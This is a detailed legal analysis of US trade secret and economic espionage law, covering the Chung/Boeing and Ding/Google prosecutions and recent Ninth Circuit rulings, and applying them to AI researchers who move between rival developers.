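Chung went to China again in September 2002, at about the time he lost his job. Shortly before the trip, he downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications from Boeing's Shuttle Drawing System, a restricted database. He used correction fluid on more than a third of them to hide his user name, the date or other information. He covered a warning on one that the contents were proprietary, and wrote Mak's name and telephone numbers on another. In his journal entries for the trip, he mentioned only tourist activities.

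All of that happened before the five-year period began. Within the period, prosecutors could show the following:

| Date | What Chung did |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2003 | Wrote to Gu Weihao; nobody knows what the letter contained |
| Early 2003 | Recorded 21 sessions of entering and organising "spec material" |
| 28 March 2003 | Created a second computer file to index the shuttle specifications |
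| September–November 2003 | Downloaded more specifications at Boeing |
| 15 December 2003 | Last changed the two index files |
| 27 December 2003 | Travelled to China |
| November 2004–August 2006 | Recorded getting rid of old newspapers 27 times |
| August–September 2006 | Threw away Boeing documents inside newspapers |
| 11 September 2006 | Still had about 300,000 pages at home |

Chung finished the index less than two weeks before flying to China. The timing looks suspicious, but there was no direct evidence of what he did there or whether he handed over any of the specifications.

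### How the courts inferred continuing intent

Carney concluded that Chung had been a Chinese agent for more than thirty years. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether any rational judge could have reached the guilty verdicts on this evidence.

On economic espionage, Graber began with the 1980s, when Chung had supplied technical information at China's request. He had lectured in China on the shuttle as recently as 2001, and in 2006 he still had thousands of documents of the same general kind. She held that a judge could infer that he still intended to help China during the period at issue, and that this intent covered the trade secrets as well as the other documents. Chung said he had kept the papers to write a book about the shuttle, but only his own testimony supported this.

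To convict Chung of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors also had to show that a Chinese official was still directing or controlling him after February 2003. Graber relied on the specifications that Chung had started downloading before one trip to China. After the trip, he downloaded more and spent months indexing them. She thought a judge could find that he did such tedious work "because someone in China wanted him to". She also read Gu Weihao's 1987 letter as passing Chung on to Mak as his new "handler", which could explain how the arrangement continued after Gu retired.

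This reasoning has a gap because most of the evidence that Chung was preparing and disguising material concerns the specifications, which were not among the six charged documents. The government did not allege that the specifications contained trade secrets. Graber mentioned no sign that Chung had indexed the antenna or Delta IV papers or covered up their markings. None of the Chinese requests she described mentioned the antenna or the Delta IV, though some were about the shuttle in general. The court therefore had to rely on Chung's handling of other papers, and on what he had done some twenty years earlier, to infer why he kept the six documents.

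The "pack rat" defence could explain the size of the collection, but it does not explain why Chung painted over his user name. The concealment shows that he knew he should not have the documents, but not who was meant to benefit, since an engineer who was only breaking company rules might hide them too. The connection to China depended on his history, his trips and Mak's name on one page. Together, these make the verdict reasonable, though by 2006 Chung may have been an old man with a large archive and no current plan for it.

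Graber called the conspiracy charge "the difficult issue". Carney had found that Chung was still conspiring with Gu Weihao, Mak and seven other people during the period. The appeals court upheld only the finding about Mak. It held that a single letter of unknown content could not show a continuing plot with Gu Weihao, who had last asked for information fifteen years earlier. The evidence of a conspiracy with Mak was also weak. It consisted of their agreement in the 1980s, the name and numbers on the specification, and Chung's work on the files in 2003. Chung's journals record only two social visits with Mak after 1992, in 1995 and 2002. The court still considered the evidence enough for a rational judge to find that the two were conspiring during the period.

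The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, later cited Graber's rule that intent alone is enough for economic espionage, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*. But the rule does not settle how much evidence is needed to prove intent, and Linwei Ding's judge ruled in his favor on that question.

### Whether the antenna papers were trade secrets

Chung did not dispute on appeal that the two Delta IV documents contained trade secrets. According to prosecutors' closing arguments, reported in *First U.S. Economic Espionage Trial Wraps Up*, Boeing had spent $50 million and used 30 engineers over five years to develop the technology, and employees had to lock away paper copies every night. The antenna documents were more ordinary, and Chung argued that they contained no trade secrets.

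In the 1990s NASA considered replacing the shuttle's dish antenna with a phased array, a flat panel of many small elements. Boeing was competing with other companies to supply the antenna. It also had the sole contract for fitting new equipment into the shuttle. For the antenna, this meant working out whether the shuttle's body could take a larger opening and how to get rid of the antenna's heat. Two of Chung's documents listed the tasks and labour hours for the fitting work. The other two were slide presentations with details such as the number of elements in Boeing's proposed antenna. NASA eventually decided against putting a phased array on the shuttle.

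The defence's best argument against secrecy was that Boeing engineers had presented information similar to that in the slides at a NASA-sponsored conference, with competitors in the audience. Graber agreed that they had, but found that they had not revealed the number of elements, and that this omission was enough to keep the slides secret. The defence did not contest that Boeing had kept the lists of tasks and hours private.

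**Reasonable measures.** Boeing had not locked up any of the four documents and had marked only the two presentations as proprietary, so the defence could contrast them with the Delta IV papers. Graber nevertheless accepted the plant's general security as sufficient. Guards checked identification at the entrance, and Boeing reserved the right to search employees' bags and cars. It trained staff not to share documents with outsiders, and Chung had signed a confidentiality agreement. An owner can therefore satisfy this element without giving each document special protection.

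**Economic value.** Chung's lawyer, Bienert, had told Judge Carney that the antenna papers dealt with the effect on the shuttle's body, not with its radar or communications. Boeing also had no competitors for the work of fitting the antenna, which made it harder for the prosecution to show that the papers had economic value. Emad Farag, a Boeing engineer, testified that a competitor might bid for the work when the sole contract ran out. The lists would show such a company how Boeing organised its engineering and what each type of work cost. Judge Graber inferred that it could then underbid Boeing on the tasks where Boeing was least efficient, much as Lockheed's cost papers could have helped Boeing to price its launches. Farag said the number of antenna elements in the slides showed that Boeing could do without an active cooling system and also affected the antenna's cost. Other companies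 were competing to develop the antenna, so the number had value even though NASA never installed the antenna.

This reasoning concerns how Boeing competes with other bidders, although Chung allegedly acted to benefit China. Prosecutors had to show only that secrecy was valuable to Boeing and, separately, that Chung meant to help China. They did not have to prove that Chinese engineers could use a table of Boeing's labour hours.

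At trial the prosecution had also submitted a State Department certificate stating that the six documents contained export-controlled technical data. Chung's lawyers had no chance to question the official who signed it, and the government conceded on appeal that the court should not have admitted the certificate. Graber held that the error was harmless, because information can be a trade secret whether or not the government restricts its export.

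### The withheld evidence

Prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence. If they don't, a court can overturn the conviction, but only if there is a reasonable probability that the evidence would have changed the result. Chung claimed that the prosecution had failed to hand over three documents.

Two of the documents came from Boeing. William Novak, Chung's former supervisor, had helped write a summary of how sensitive the papers from Chung's house were, and had later prepared a spreadsheet on the trial exhibits. Boeing handed over the summary shortly before the trial, but the defence did not notice it among the other papers until the trial was under way. Boeing produced the spreadsheet a week later. The defence could still call Novak back and question him about both. Chung's lawyer admitted that the delay had not "ultimately prejudiced" the defence, so this part of the claim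 failed.

The third document was an FBI agent's record of a telephone interview with Professor Gu, the recipient of the 1979 letter. Gu at first denied knowing Chung or receiving anything from him. When the agent read out Gu's own letter of thanks, he accepted that he must have received the materials but still did not remember Chung. Prosecutors did not tell the defence about the interview. Chung's lawyers learned only after the trial that Gu was living in the United States as a naturalised citizen. Gu told them that the materials could have come from textbooks and other publications, and that Chinese intellectuals all over the world used the phrase "Four Modernizations" without meaning to support the regime.

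Graber held that the record was not favourable evidence in itself because it showed only that Gu had forgotten Chung. She added that even if it had led the defence to Gu in time, his explanation would not have changed the verdict, because the 1985 letters to Chen Qinan also showed Chung's wish to help China. She is probably right about the verdict, but Carney had emphasised that Chung called China his "motherland", and according to the Associated Press that word came from a letter to the Harbin institute. Gu could have given the judge a more innocent reading of it.

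The court also allowed the unaddressed list from Mak's home as evidence. Agents had found it in an envelope addressed to Mak, with his sister's name in the return address. Chung argued that nothing connected the list to him. Graber replied that Chung had access to the information requested in it, including standards for manufacturing the F-15, and that agents had found matching documents in his house. She accepted that the list might be weaker evidence because it named no recipient.

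### The outcome on each count

Carney announced his verdict on 16 July 2009 and sent Chung straight to jail as a flight risk. The defence still maintained that Chung had taken risks but had not committed a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer convicted of espionage*. The Ninth Circuit upheld every conviction on 26 September 2011.

| Count | Charge | Verdict | On appeal |
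|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | Guilty | Upheld, but only for a conspiracy with Mak |
| 2 and 4 | Economic espionage: lists of antenna tasks and hours | Guilty | Upheld |
| 3 and 5 | Economic espionage: antenna presentations | Guilty | Upheld |
| 6 and 7 | Economic espionage: Delta IV documents | Guilty | Upheld |
| 10 | Acting as an unregistered foreign agent | Guilty | Upheld |
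| 11 | Obstruction of justice | Not guilty | – |
| 14 | False statement to federal agents | Guilty | Upheld |
| 8, 9, 12, 13 and 15 | Other charges | Dismissed at the government's request | – |

The false statement was Chung's claim that Novak had let him take the documents home when their group moved to a smaller building in 1999. Novak testified that he had told his engineers to put obsolete papers in designated dumpsters and box up the rest for secure storage. He did not recall giving Chung permission, but he admitted that engineers sometimes took work home for a few days. Graber accepted that Novak had not directly contradicted Chung. She held that a judge could still infer that Chung had lied, because several engineers said they were never allowed to keep documents permanently and Boeing had disposed of the old ones carefully.

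### The sentence and the guideline for defence secrets

On 8 February 2010 Carney sentenced Chung, then 73, to 15 years and eight months in prison, followed by three years of supervision. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010) quotes Carney as saying that he could not "put a price tag" on national security and wanted to tell China to "stop sending your spies here". Chung had been a US citizen for 37 years, and critics of such prosecutions object to remarks like these, among other things. At the hearing Chung said he loved the United States and denied spying. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer gets 15 years in spying for China* reported that it remained unclear whether he had acted out of loyalty to China or for money.

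The sentence depended partly on which federal sentencing guideline applied. The guidelines give each offence a level, and higher levels mean longer terms. Economic espionage starts at level 6 and rises with the financial loss, which is hard to measure when nobody can show that the papers reached anyone. Acting as an unregistered foreign agent had no guideline, so Carney had to choose the closest match, and he picked the one for gathering national defence information, which starts at level 30. Before other adjustments, a first offender faces at most six months at level 6 and roughly eight to ten years at level 30.

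Chung's lawyers objected that the defence guideline applied only to classified information, or at least to information held by the government, and that he had possessed neither. Graber concluded that the guideline could cover unclassified material because it distinguishes only between "top secret" information and everything else. She also ruled that it made no difference that a contractor held the information, as long as it related to national defence and was not public.

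In October 2011, Chung's lawyer on appeal, John Cline, asked the court to reconsider, according to FAS's *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info*. Cline warned that the ruling invited Espionage Act prosecutions over unclassified papers that the government had never held, although the law is normally used against people who leak classified material. He may have overstated the danger, because Graber applied the guideline only by analogy and Chung faced no charge under that law, but her reasoning did draw on Espionage Act cases.

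Cline also challenged the court's statement that Chung "gathered and gave to Chinese officials" non-public information about the Delta IV, the F-15, the Chinook and an experimental space vehicle, the X-37. He said there was no evidence in the record that Chung had sent China any secret material. Given the B-1 manuals, that claim is too strong if "secret" includes information a company keeps confidential. But he had a good point about the four programmes the court named. Graber's own review of the evidence describes documents about them that Chung possessed, but does not identify any that he delivered. The Ninth Circuit denied the petition on 16 December 2011.

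An AI engineer would risk the higher starting level mainly if prosecutors added a foreign-agent charge and the research was connected to national defence. Economic espionage alone would still fall under the guideline based on financial loss.

Chung entered the federal prison complex at Butner, North Carolina, in June 2012. He tested positive for COVID-19 on 18 May 2020 and died in hospital ten days later, aged 84, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Inmate Death at FCI Butner (Low)* (2020).

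## Deciding whether what left is a trade secret or the engineer's own skill

Chung kept binders under his house and Boeing had boxes of Lockheed's papers, so nobody doubted that documents had left the companies that owned them. An AI developer whose researcher joins a rival often has much less evidence. It has to establish that the researcher took a trade secret, and not just the ability to do the job, before it asks who was meant to benefit or whether the rival is to blame.

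The developer can work through this in four steps:

1. Name the secret precisely.
2. Show that it was not public.
3. Show how the company protected it.
4. Show that it left.

A claim can fail at any of these steps. To sue the rival for using the secret, the developer also needs evidence of that use, which is hard to find when the product is a trained model.

### Naming the secret

A company that has lost files is tempted to claim everything in them as a trade secret. Quintara Biosciences, a DNA-sequencing company in California, sued a former business partner over nine secrets with names such as "marketing plan" and "computer software code". According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (2025), the trial judge told Quintara to number its secrets and list the elements of each, as a patent does. Quintara produced a list of eleven, and the judge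 struck out nine as too vague before the company could gather evidence about them.

The Ninth Circuit held that the judge had acted too early. California law requires an owner to identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has no such rule, so an owner suing under it can refine its description as the evidence comes in. The court recognised that owners have a commercial reason to start vaguely, because a precise claim shows a rival where the real secrets are.

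But by trial, the owner must separate the secret from what the trade generally knows and from the "special knowledge" of people skilled in the trade, and broad categories are not precise enough to do that. The cinema company Imax lost a claim before trial because it had answered a written question about its secrets too vaguely (Main and Lambert, 2025, *9th Circ.'s Trade Secrets Ruling Is A Win For DTSA Plaintiffs*).

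Two days after the Quintara ruling, the same court revived a verdict against Boeing. Zunum Aero, an aerospace start-up, had given confidential information to Boeing, which was an investor in the company. A jury found that Boeing had misappropriated 11 of 19 alleged secrets, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, partly because he thought Zunum had not identified any of them clearly enough. The Ninth Circuit said in *Zunum Aero, Inc. v. The Boeing Company* (2025) that an owner "need not precisely define the boundaries" of a secret. It was enough that the jurors had a list briefly describing each item and that witnesses had explained the items by number and given examples. The ruling applied Washington state law and does not bind later courts. *Ninth Circuit Rejects Boeing’s Bid to Rehear Appeal of Trade Secret Loss* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the court declined to reconsider it in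 August 2026.

Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Pleading Remains ‘Amorphous’ After 9th Cir. Cases* (2025) puts the Zunum verdict at $72 million and reports that lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings made the standard clearer. D’Amore (2025), in *Quintara Clarifies — and Complicates — Trade Secret Identification Under the DTSA*, objects to treating the precision of a trade secret's description as a question of fact that a jury might decide. The objection is a good one because a defendant who learns only at trial exactly what the secret is has little chance to search published work for the same idea.

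This step will be harder for an AI developer than it would have been for Boeing with the Delta IV papers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its rival OpenAI in 2025. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* lists what xAI claimed as secret, including the full source code and architecture of its Grok model, its methods for splitting text into units the model can process, its data centre cabling and its product plans. Some of this is probably secret. But large language models have much in common, so xAI would have to identify the parts of Grok that differ from published designs. The best evidence is a numbered list of the secrets, with the file and version of each, who developed it and when, and how it differs from published practice.

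### Where general skill begins

The rule about "special knowledge" protects engineers as well as rivals. An employer can't claim what skilled people in the field know, even if the engineer learned it at the employer's expense. For example, experienced researchers at different companies can tell from a graph of a model's errors that a training run is about to fail, so this is general skill. But suppose one company ran its own tests to find the exact error level at which its software abandons a run and restarts it. That level is a fact about the company's system and may be a trade secret.

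A practical test is whether a competent researcher who had never worked at the company would know the information or could soon work it out. Textbooks, the departing researcher's earlier publications and testimony from people at other companies help to answer that. An owner has a weak claim if its description of the secret would also describe the skills of anyone experienced in the field.

The jury in a criminal trial might not get a separate instruction about general skill. Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's pigment process to Chinese companies, asked for one, and the judge refused. Dechert explains that the appeals court thought the instruction unnecessary, partly because the judge had already told jurors that people may develop technology independently. An engineer on trial therefore has to argue from the definition of a trade secret, by showing that people in the trade already knew the information.

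AI researchers change jobs often, so a secret that one developer claims may have come from a researcher's earlier employer. This issue arose when Comet Technologies, which makes components for chip-making equipment, sued its competitor XP Power over files that three engineers had taken. XP wanted to show that one of them, Christopher Mason, had brought some of the technology to Comet from an earlier employer, Advanced Energy. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to keep most of this evidence from the jury, because it showed only that Advanced Energy had used similar elements. Judge David Hamilton dissented, pointing out that the federal Act lets only a rightful owner sue and that Mason had worked on one of the disputed sensors at Advanced Energy. Comet considered even that sensor's name sensitive enough to black out of the court papers. A developer that hires from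 its rivals should expect the same argument about its own secrets.

### Who must prove that a secret was hard to discover

The main ruling in the Comet case was about the second step, showing that the information was not public. While Mason still worked at Comet, he told a recruiter for XP that he could bring a "crew" and a ready-made product design, and the recruiter sent a recording of the call to XP's chief executive. The engineers arrived with thousands of confidential files and delivered complete designs in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, and the judge added more than $17 million in legal fees.

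The Ninth Circuit set all of this aside in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) and ordered a new trial on three of the secrets. The trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove the secrets were "readily ascertainable", meaning someone could have obtained them lawfully without much difficulty or expense. Under the federal Act, the owner has to prove that they were not. On this point, the jury had to decide what XP or another expert could have learned by lawful means, such as taking apart a product on sale, rather than what XP had done.

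XP's expert, Joshua Phinney, testified that engineers could measure the dimensions of components in products already on the market, and that other companies' patents disclosed some of the concepts. Comet cross-examined him mostly about XP's misconduct, which didn't rebut his testimony. Comet had a stronger answer in its own expert's description of test data that was "the key" to choosing the right components, because nobody could get that data by taking a product apart. But Comet had based its damages on its total development costs for each secret, so the court could not tell how much of the award was for information that a rival could have measured.

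Comet had also sued under California law but dropped those claims during the trial to simplify the case. California has different rules for identifying the secret and for reverse engineering.

| | Defend Trade Secrets Act | California law |
|---|---|---|
| When the owner must identify the secret | During the case, and precisely by trial | Before discovery begins |
| Who has to prove whether it was easy to discover | The owner | The defendant |
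| What matters | What the defendant or others could have learned lawfully | What the defendant actually learned lawfully |

In *9th Circ. Ruling Exposes A Flaw In Federal Trade Secrets Law*, Wiseman and Weikel (2026) criticise the federal rule because it depends on whether the defendant could have obtained the information properly, while California's depends on whether it did. Under the federal rule, a company that copied a file can indeed win by showing that it could have found the information by lawful means. But the information must be *readily* ascertainable. A design choice that anyone can read in a model with public weights meets that test, but a training method is still secret if a rival would need months of experiments and $5 million of computing time to recover it.

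All three judges agreed that the instruction was wrong, and Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented only because he thought it had not affected the verdict. Comet Technologies asked the Supreme Court in September 2026 for more time to seek review (*Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time*, 2026). It wanted to ask which side must show that a mistaken instruction affected the result, so the rule on reverse engineering is likely to stand whatever the Court decides. The criminal offences use the same definition of a trade secret, and prosecutors must prove each part of it beyond reasonable doubt.

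### Secrets made of public parts

The combination of components in a modern AI model can be a trade secret even though almost every component appears in a published paper. The judge in Liew's trial told the jury that public information can become a trade secret when somebody combines it in a novel way, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the instruction in *United States v. Liew* (2017).

Liew argued on appeal that a combination should not count as a trade secret if a skilled person could reproduce it from the public parts without undue difficulty. He had not raised this at trial, and according to JD Supra, the court held only that he had failed to show the jury instruction was wrong. Since the Comet ruling, however, the owner in a federal lawsuit has had to address this point, because a combination that experts could easily assemble is readily ascertainable.

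Both sides in Liew's case accepted that publication in patents and textbooks destroys secrecy. They disagreed about whether the published material was the same as DuPont's, and whether anyone could build a working plant from it. AI developers can similarly ask whether a competent team could train a comparable model from the published papers without a long search for the right settings. If it could not, the papers have not disclosed the combination of settings. The owner should be able to show its own search with dated records of the settings it tried and rejected.

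### Protection and departure

The third step is usually the easiest. As Chung's case showed, a company's general security can be enough. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI said in its complaint that it restricted the Grok code to a small group, monitored unusual downloads, and had departing employees certify that they had returned or deleted its material. A developer is more likely to fail this step because of its own habits. If any employee can open the file, or researchers discuss the method freely with friends at other companies, the confidentiality agreement looks like a formality.

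The owner needs server logs, cloud account records or the contents of a seized laptop to show that the named secret was among the files that left. A log that records only "12 gigabytes copied" is not enough.

A secret in someone's memory leaves no such record, so proof would have to come from the new workplace. If a new hire types an unusual set of values into a shared document in the first week, with no experiments behind them, that is fairly good evidence that the values came from the previous employer. A colleague's notes of a conversation could also be evidence.

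Knowledge of what does not work is the hardest kind to trace, because a person uses it by not doing something. It can still be valuable. If a company tests twenty ideas at $500,000 each and eighteen fail, a rival that knows which eighteen to skip saves $9 million. But no court could sensibly order a researcher to repeat an experiment that the researcher knows will fail, and other companies often discover the same failures on their own. An owner has a reasonable claim to a detailed table of failed runs and their results, but a much weaker claim to the researcher's impression that an approach is unpromising.

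### Why California rejects "inevitable disclosure"

Some employers try to avoid the problem of proof by arguing that the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee can't help using the former employer's secrets. Lawyers call this argument inevitable disclosure. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from starting work at Quaker for several months. The manager knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans, and the court doubted that he could avoid using them while running a competing business.

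The theory has some psychological truth, since a researcher who knows that a training method failed can't plan next year's experiments as if it might succeed. But the theory would apply to nearly every experienced AI researcher who moved to a competitor, and most strongly to the best informed.

California courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine. According to Beck Reed Riden, a state appeals court reasoned in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002) that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement, which California does not allow. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp.* (2010), another California court held that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation. Federal criminal law is stricter about possession, as Chung's conviction shows.

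An employer with evidence of copying can base its case on that evidence rather than on how similar the engineer's old and new jobs are. xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading its source code to a personal account. It obtained a temporary order that kept Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. The order depended on what Li had allegedly done with the files.

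### A researcher with a file, a number and a hunch

Suppose a researcher leaves one San Francisco developer for another. The researcher's personal laptop holds a configuration file with about 300 settings for the old employer's latest training run. The researcher also remembers that run's learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the model changes at each training step and how that amount rises and falls over the run, and has a sense of which experiments failed there over the past two years.

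**The configuration file** is probably a trade secret. Most of the settings may be standard, but the developer found the combination through expensive trials and has never published it. The download log shows that the file left the company, and the researcher had no right to keep a copy. The new employer's lawyers would try to match each line to published papers, so the developer should identify the forty or so settings that matter and explain how they work together. The claim would fail if the developer had released the same file with an open model.

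**The learning-rate schedule** could be a trade secret or part of the researcher's own skill. Raising the rate gradually at the start and lowering it towards the end is common practice, and the researcher may do that anywhere. But the exact values are a trade secret if the developer found them through its own tests and they perform clearly better than published ones, even though the researcher copied nothing. The researcher may take the new job knowing those values, but may not enter them into the new employer's system. Running new tests is a good defence only if the researcher did not use the old values to choose what to test.

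A researcher's sense of which approaches failed is mostly general skill. It has merged with everything else the researcher has learned, and the old employer would struggle to describe it as a distinct trade secret. A specific finding, such as the model size at which a named method breaks down, could qualify as one. But if the researcher never proposes that method at the new job, the old employer will probably never have a case.

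In practice the file is the greatest danger to the researcher, and also the easiest thing to leave behind. A jury that has seen it may also not believe that the matching numbers in the schedule came from memory or fresh tests.

### Proving use inside a trained model

A company can tell that a rival has its customer list when the rival starts calling its customers. A trained model reveals much less, because nobody can work out from its weights the learning-rate schedule or the line of code that produced them. Beck Reed Riden argues that the problem is worse because even the developers don't fully understand their models, and cites the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic admitting this.

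An owner can show that a rival trained a model with stolen code without explaining how the model works internally. The evidence is in the rival's ordinary records, including its code repository, experiment logs and internal messages. In Zunum's case, messages suggested that Boeing staff planned to change their own designs to include Zunum's information, and others discussed how hard the technology was to replicate. The main obstacle is getting these records, because the rival holds them and the owner must first persuade a judge that its claim is plausible enough to justify discovery.

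Until then the owner has to rely on what it can see from outside. Three kinds of sign have persuaded judges in software and engineering cases:

- **Speed.** Former employees of WeRide, a self-driving car company, founded a competitor that demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of them left. WeRide's expert said that independent development in that time was impossible, and the judge granted an injunction.
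- **Odd details.** The same competitor mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did and most others didn't. WeRide's code would have been useful only with the radar there.
- **Shared mistakes.** Autodesk's claim against another design software company survived an early challenge because the two products had identical bugs.

A rival's rapid progress is weak evidence of copying in AI, because companies release better models every few weeks. Shared mistakes are more promising evidence. A developer could plant one, such as a peculiar setting that has no effect on results, and look for it in the rival's code during discovery. Copied weights are even easier to prove, because an expert with access to both models can compare the numbers directly.

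### Innocent reasons for similar models

Even a close resemblance may have a lawful cause. Both companies may have read the same paper, which the defendant can show by pointing to the publication date. They may also have made the same discovery independently, which is common when teams with similar training and chips work on the same problem. A defendant can prove this with dated experiment logs, but a company that kept poor records will find it harder to defend honest work.

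How much a rival can learn by reverse engineering depends on what the developer has released. Anyone can read the architecture of a model with public weights. Someone who can only send questions to a model may learn much about its abilities and behavior, but will not recover the training data or the settings.

The most contentious explanation is distillation, in which a company trains its own model to imitate a large number of answers collected from a rival's model. The new model may pick up the original's phrasing, reasoning style and some of its errors, and so may look as if it was built from stolen files even though nobody took any.

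The legality of distillation is itself disputed. The answers are not secret from the customers who receive them, and imitating them is arguably lawful reverse engineering. But developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, and a company that opens accounts under false names may be committing misrepresentation, which the federal Act lists as an improper means. *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) gives some support to the case against distillation. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, held that using a program to copy insurance quotes from a public website, in quantities no person could collect by hand, might be improper even though each quote was public. A rival that says it used distillation may therefore rebut the charge that it used stolen files but expose itself to a claim for breach of contract, and possibly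 to a different trade secret claim.

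## Proving that a theft was meant to benefit a foreign government

Prosecutors can charge an engineer who took a trade secret with economic espionage as well as theft if they can prove that the engineer intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign state. Two courts accepted such proof against Chung, although prosecutors could not show that he had sent China anything during the years the charges covered.

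The closest AI equivalent is the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose espionage convictions Judge Vince Chhabria threw out. Nearly all the evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state dated from late 2023, months after the copying prosecutors charged.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes his main task as making AI work run efficiently on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Google buys from another company. The job gave him access to confidential designs for the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that manages them. His employment agreement barred him from using this information for anyone but Google, keeping copies after he left, or doing outside work that competed with Google.

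Ding began copying files on 21 May 2022. Google's security system monitored file transfers, so he pasted the files' contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Ding kept uploading until 2 May 2023, and Google did not notice for another seven months.

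The government said he moved 1,255 documents, which it estimated at 14,000 pages. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported that the trial concerned only 105 of them. After the verdict, the Justice Department gave a figure of more than two thousand pages, which probably refers to those 105 documents. Prosecutors sorted the 105 into seven categories: three about Google's own chips, known as tensor processing units, two about its GPU systems and two about its network cards. For each category, they charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage.

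### The start-ups and the Chinese state

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Rongshu planned to develop software that speeds up AI work on GPUs, which was close to Ding's work at Google. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf.

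By the end of May 2023 Ding was also running his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. Zhisuan joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. In a document for a Zhisuan chat group, Ding described Google's computing platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) adds that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could do this.

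Neither Rongshu nor Zhisuan was a government body. Prosecutors based the link to the Chinese state on what Ding did in the last months of 2023:

- A presentation for Zhisuan's staff and potential investors cited national policies that encouraged the growth of China's AI industry.
- He applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China match international computing power. Such plans offer salaries, research money and other rewards to people who bring expertise from abroad.
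- An internal Zhisuan memo dated 14 December described plans to sell services to state-controlled bodies, including government agencies and universities.

Prosecutors also presented evidence at trial that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom chips, according to the US Department of Justice.

| Date | Google's files | Start-ups and state bodies |
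|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | First upload | |
| June 2022 | Period covered by the charges begins | Rongshu offers Ding a job |
| December 2022 | | Starts meeting investors for Rongshu in China |
| 17 April 2023 | Period covered by the charges ends | Rongshu's chief executive tells investors that Ding is its chief technology officer |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload to the first account | |
| 30 May 2023 | | Applies to MiraclePlus for Zhisuan |
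| September–October 2023 | | Earliest evidence that Chhabria cited of plans to work with state bodies |
| 17 November 2023 | | Presentation citing national AI policy |
| 24 November 2023 | | Pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2023 | Uploads more files to a second account; downloads the earlier ones to his own computer | Talent plan application; memo on state customers |

### How Google caught him

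On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the earlier uploads or either start-up. That same week a colleague was scanning Ding's badge at the office door so that he would appear to be at work in California.

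The Justice Department said he downloaded the stolen files less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he put them on his own computer after promising that he had destroyed them. On 29 December, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan in Beijing. Google then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

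Prosecutors lost some evidence of what Ding had been thinking because of that search. *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how 18 officers and agents broke down his door, and how two agents then questioned him in a car for more than three hours. They told him he was "free" but did not warn him of his right to remain silent. Chhabria ruled that a reasonable person in Ding's position would not have felt able to leave, so prosecutors could not rely on his answers. They could still use what was on his devices, because he had given up the passwords voluntarily. At trial, they would have to prove his intent mostly from documents.

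### The 2025 ruling on what counts as a benefit

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. In February 2025, they replaced those charges with 14 counts that added economic espionage. Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the case, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one.

Chhabria refused to dismiss the charges in June 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he held that section 1831 requires neither government sponsorship nor disclosure, which is consistent with Graber's ruling in Chung's appeal. He added that the benefit to the government can be reputational, strategic or tactical.

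Chhabria distinguished between benefiting the Chinese government and benefiting China as a country. He accepted one of the prosecution's three theories, that Ding meant to provide services directly to government bodies, because the Zhisuan memo supported it. He had doubts about the other two, which relied on Ding's knowledge of China's AI policies and his wish to advance the country's AI goals. It seemed "dubious" to him that Ding intended to benefit the state rather than profit from an opportunity the state was offering.

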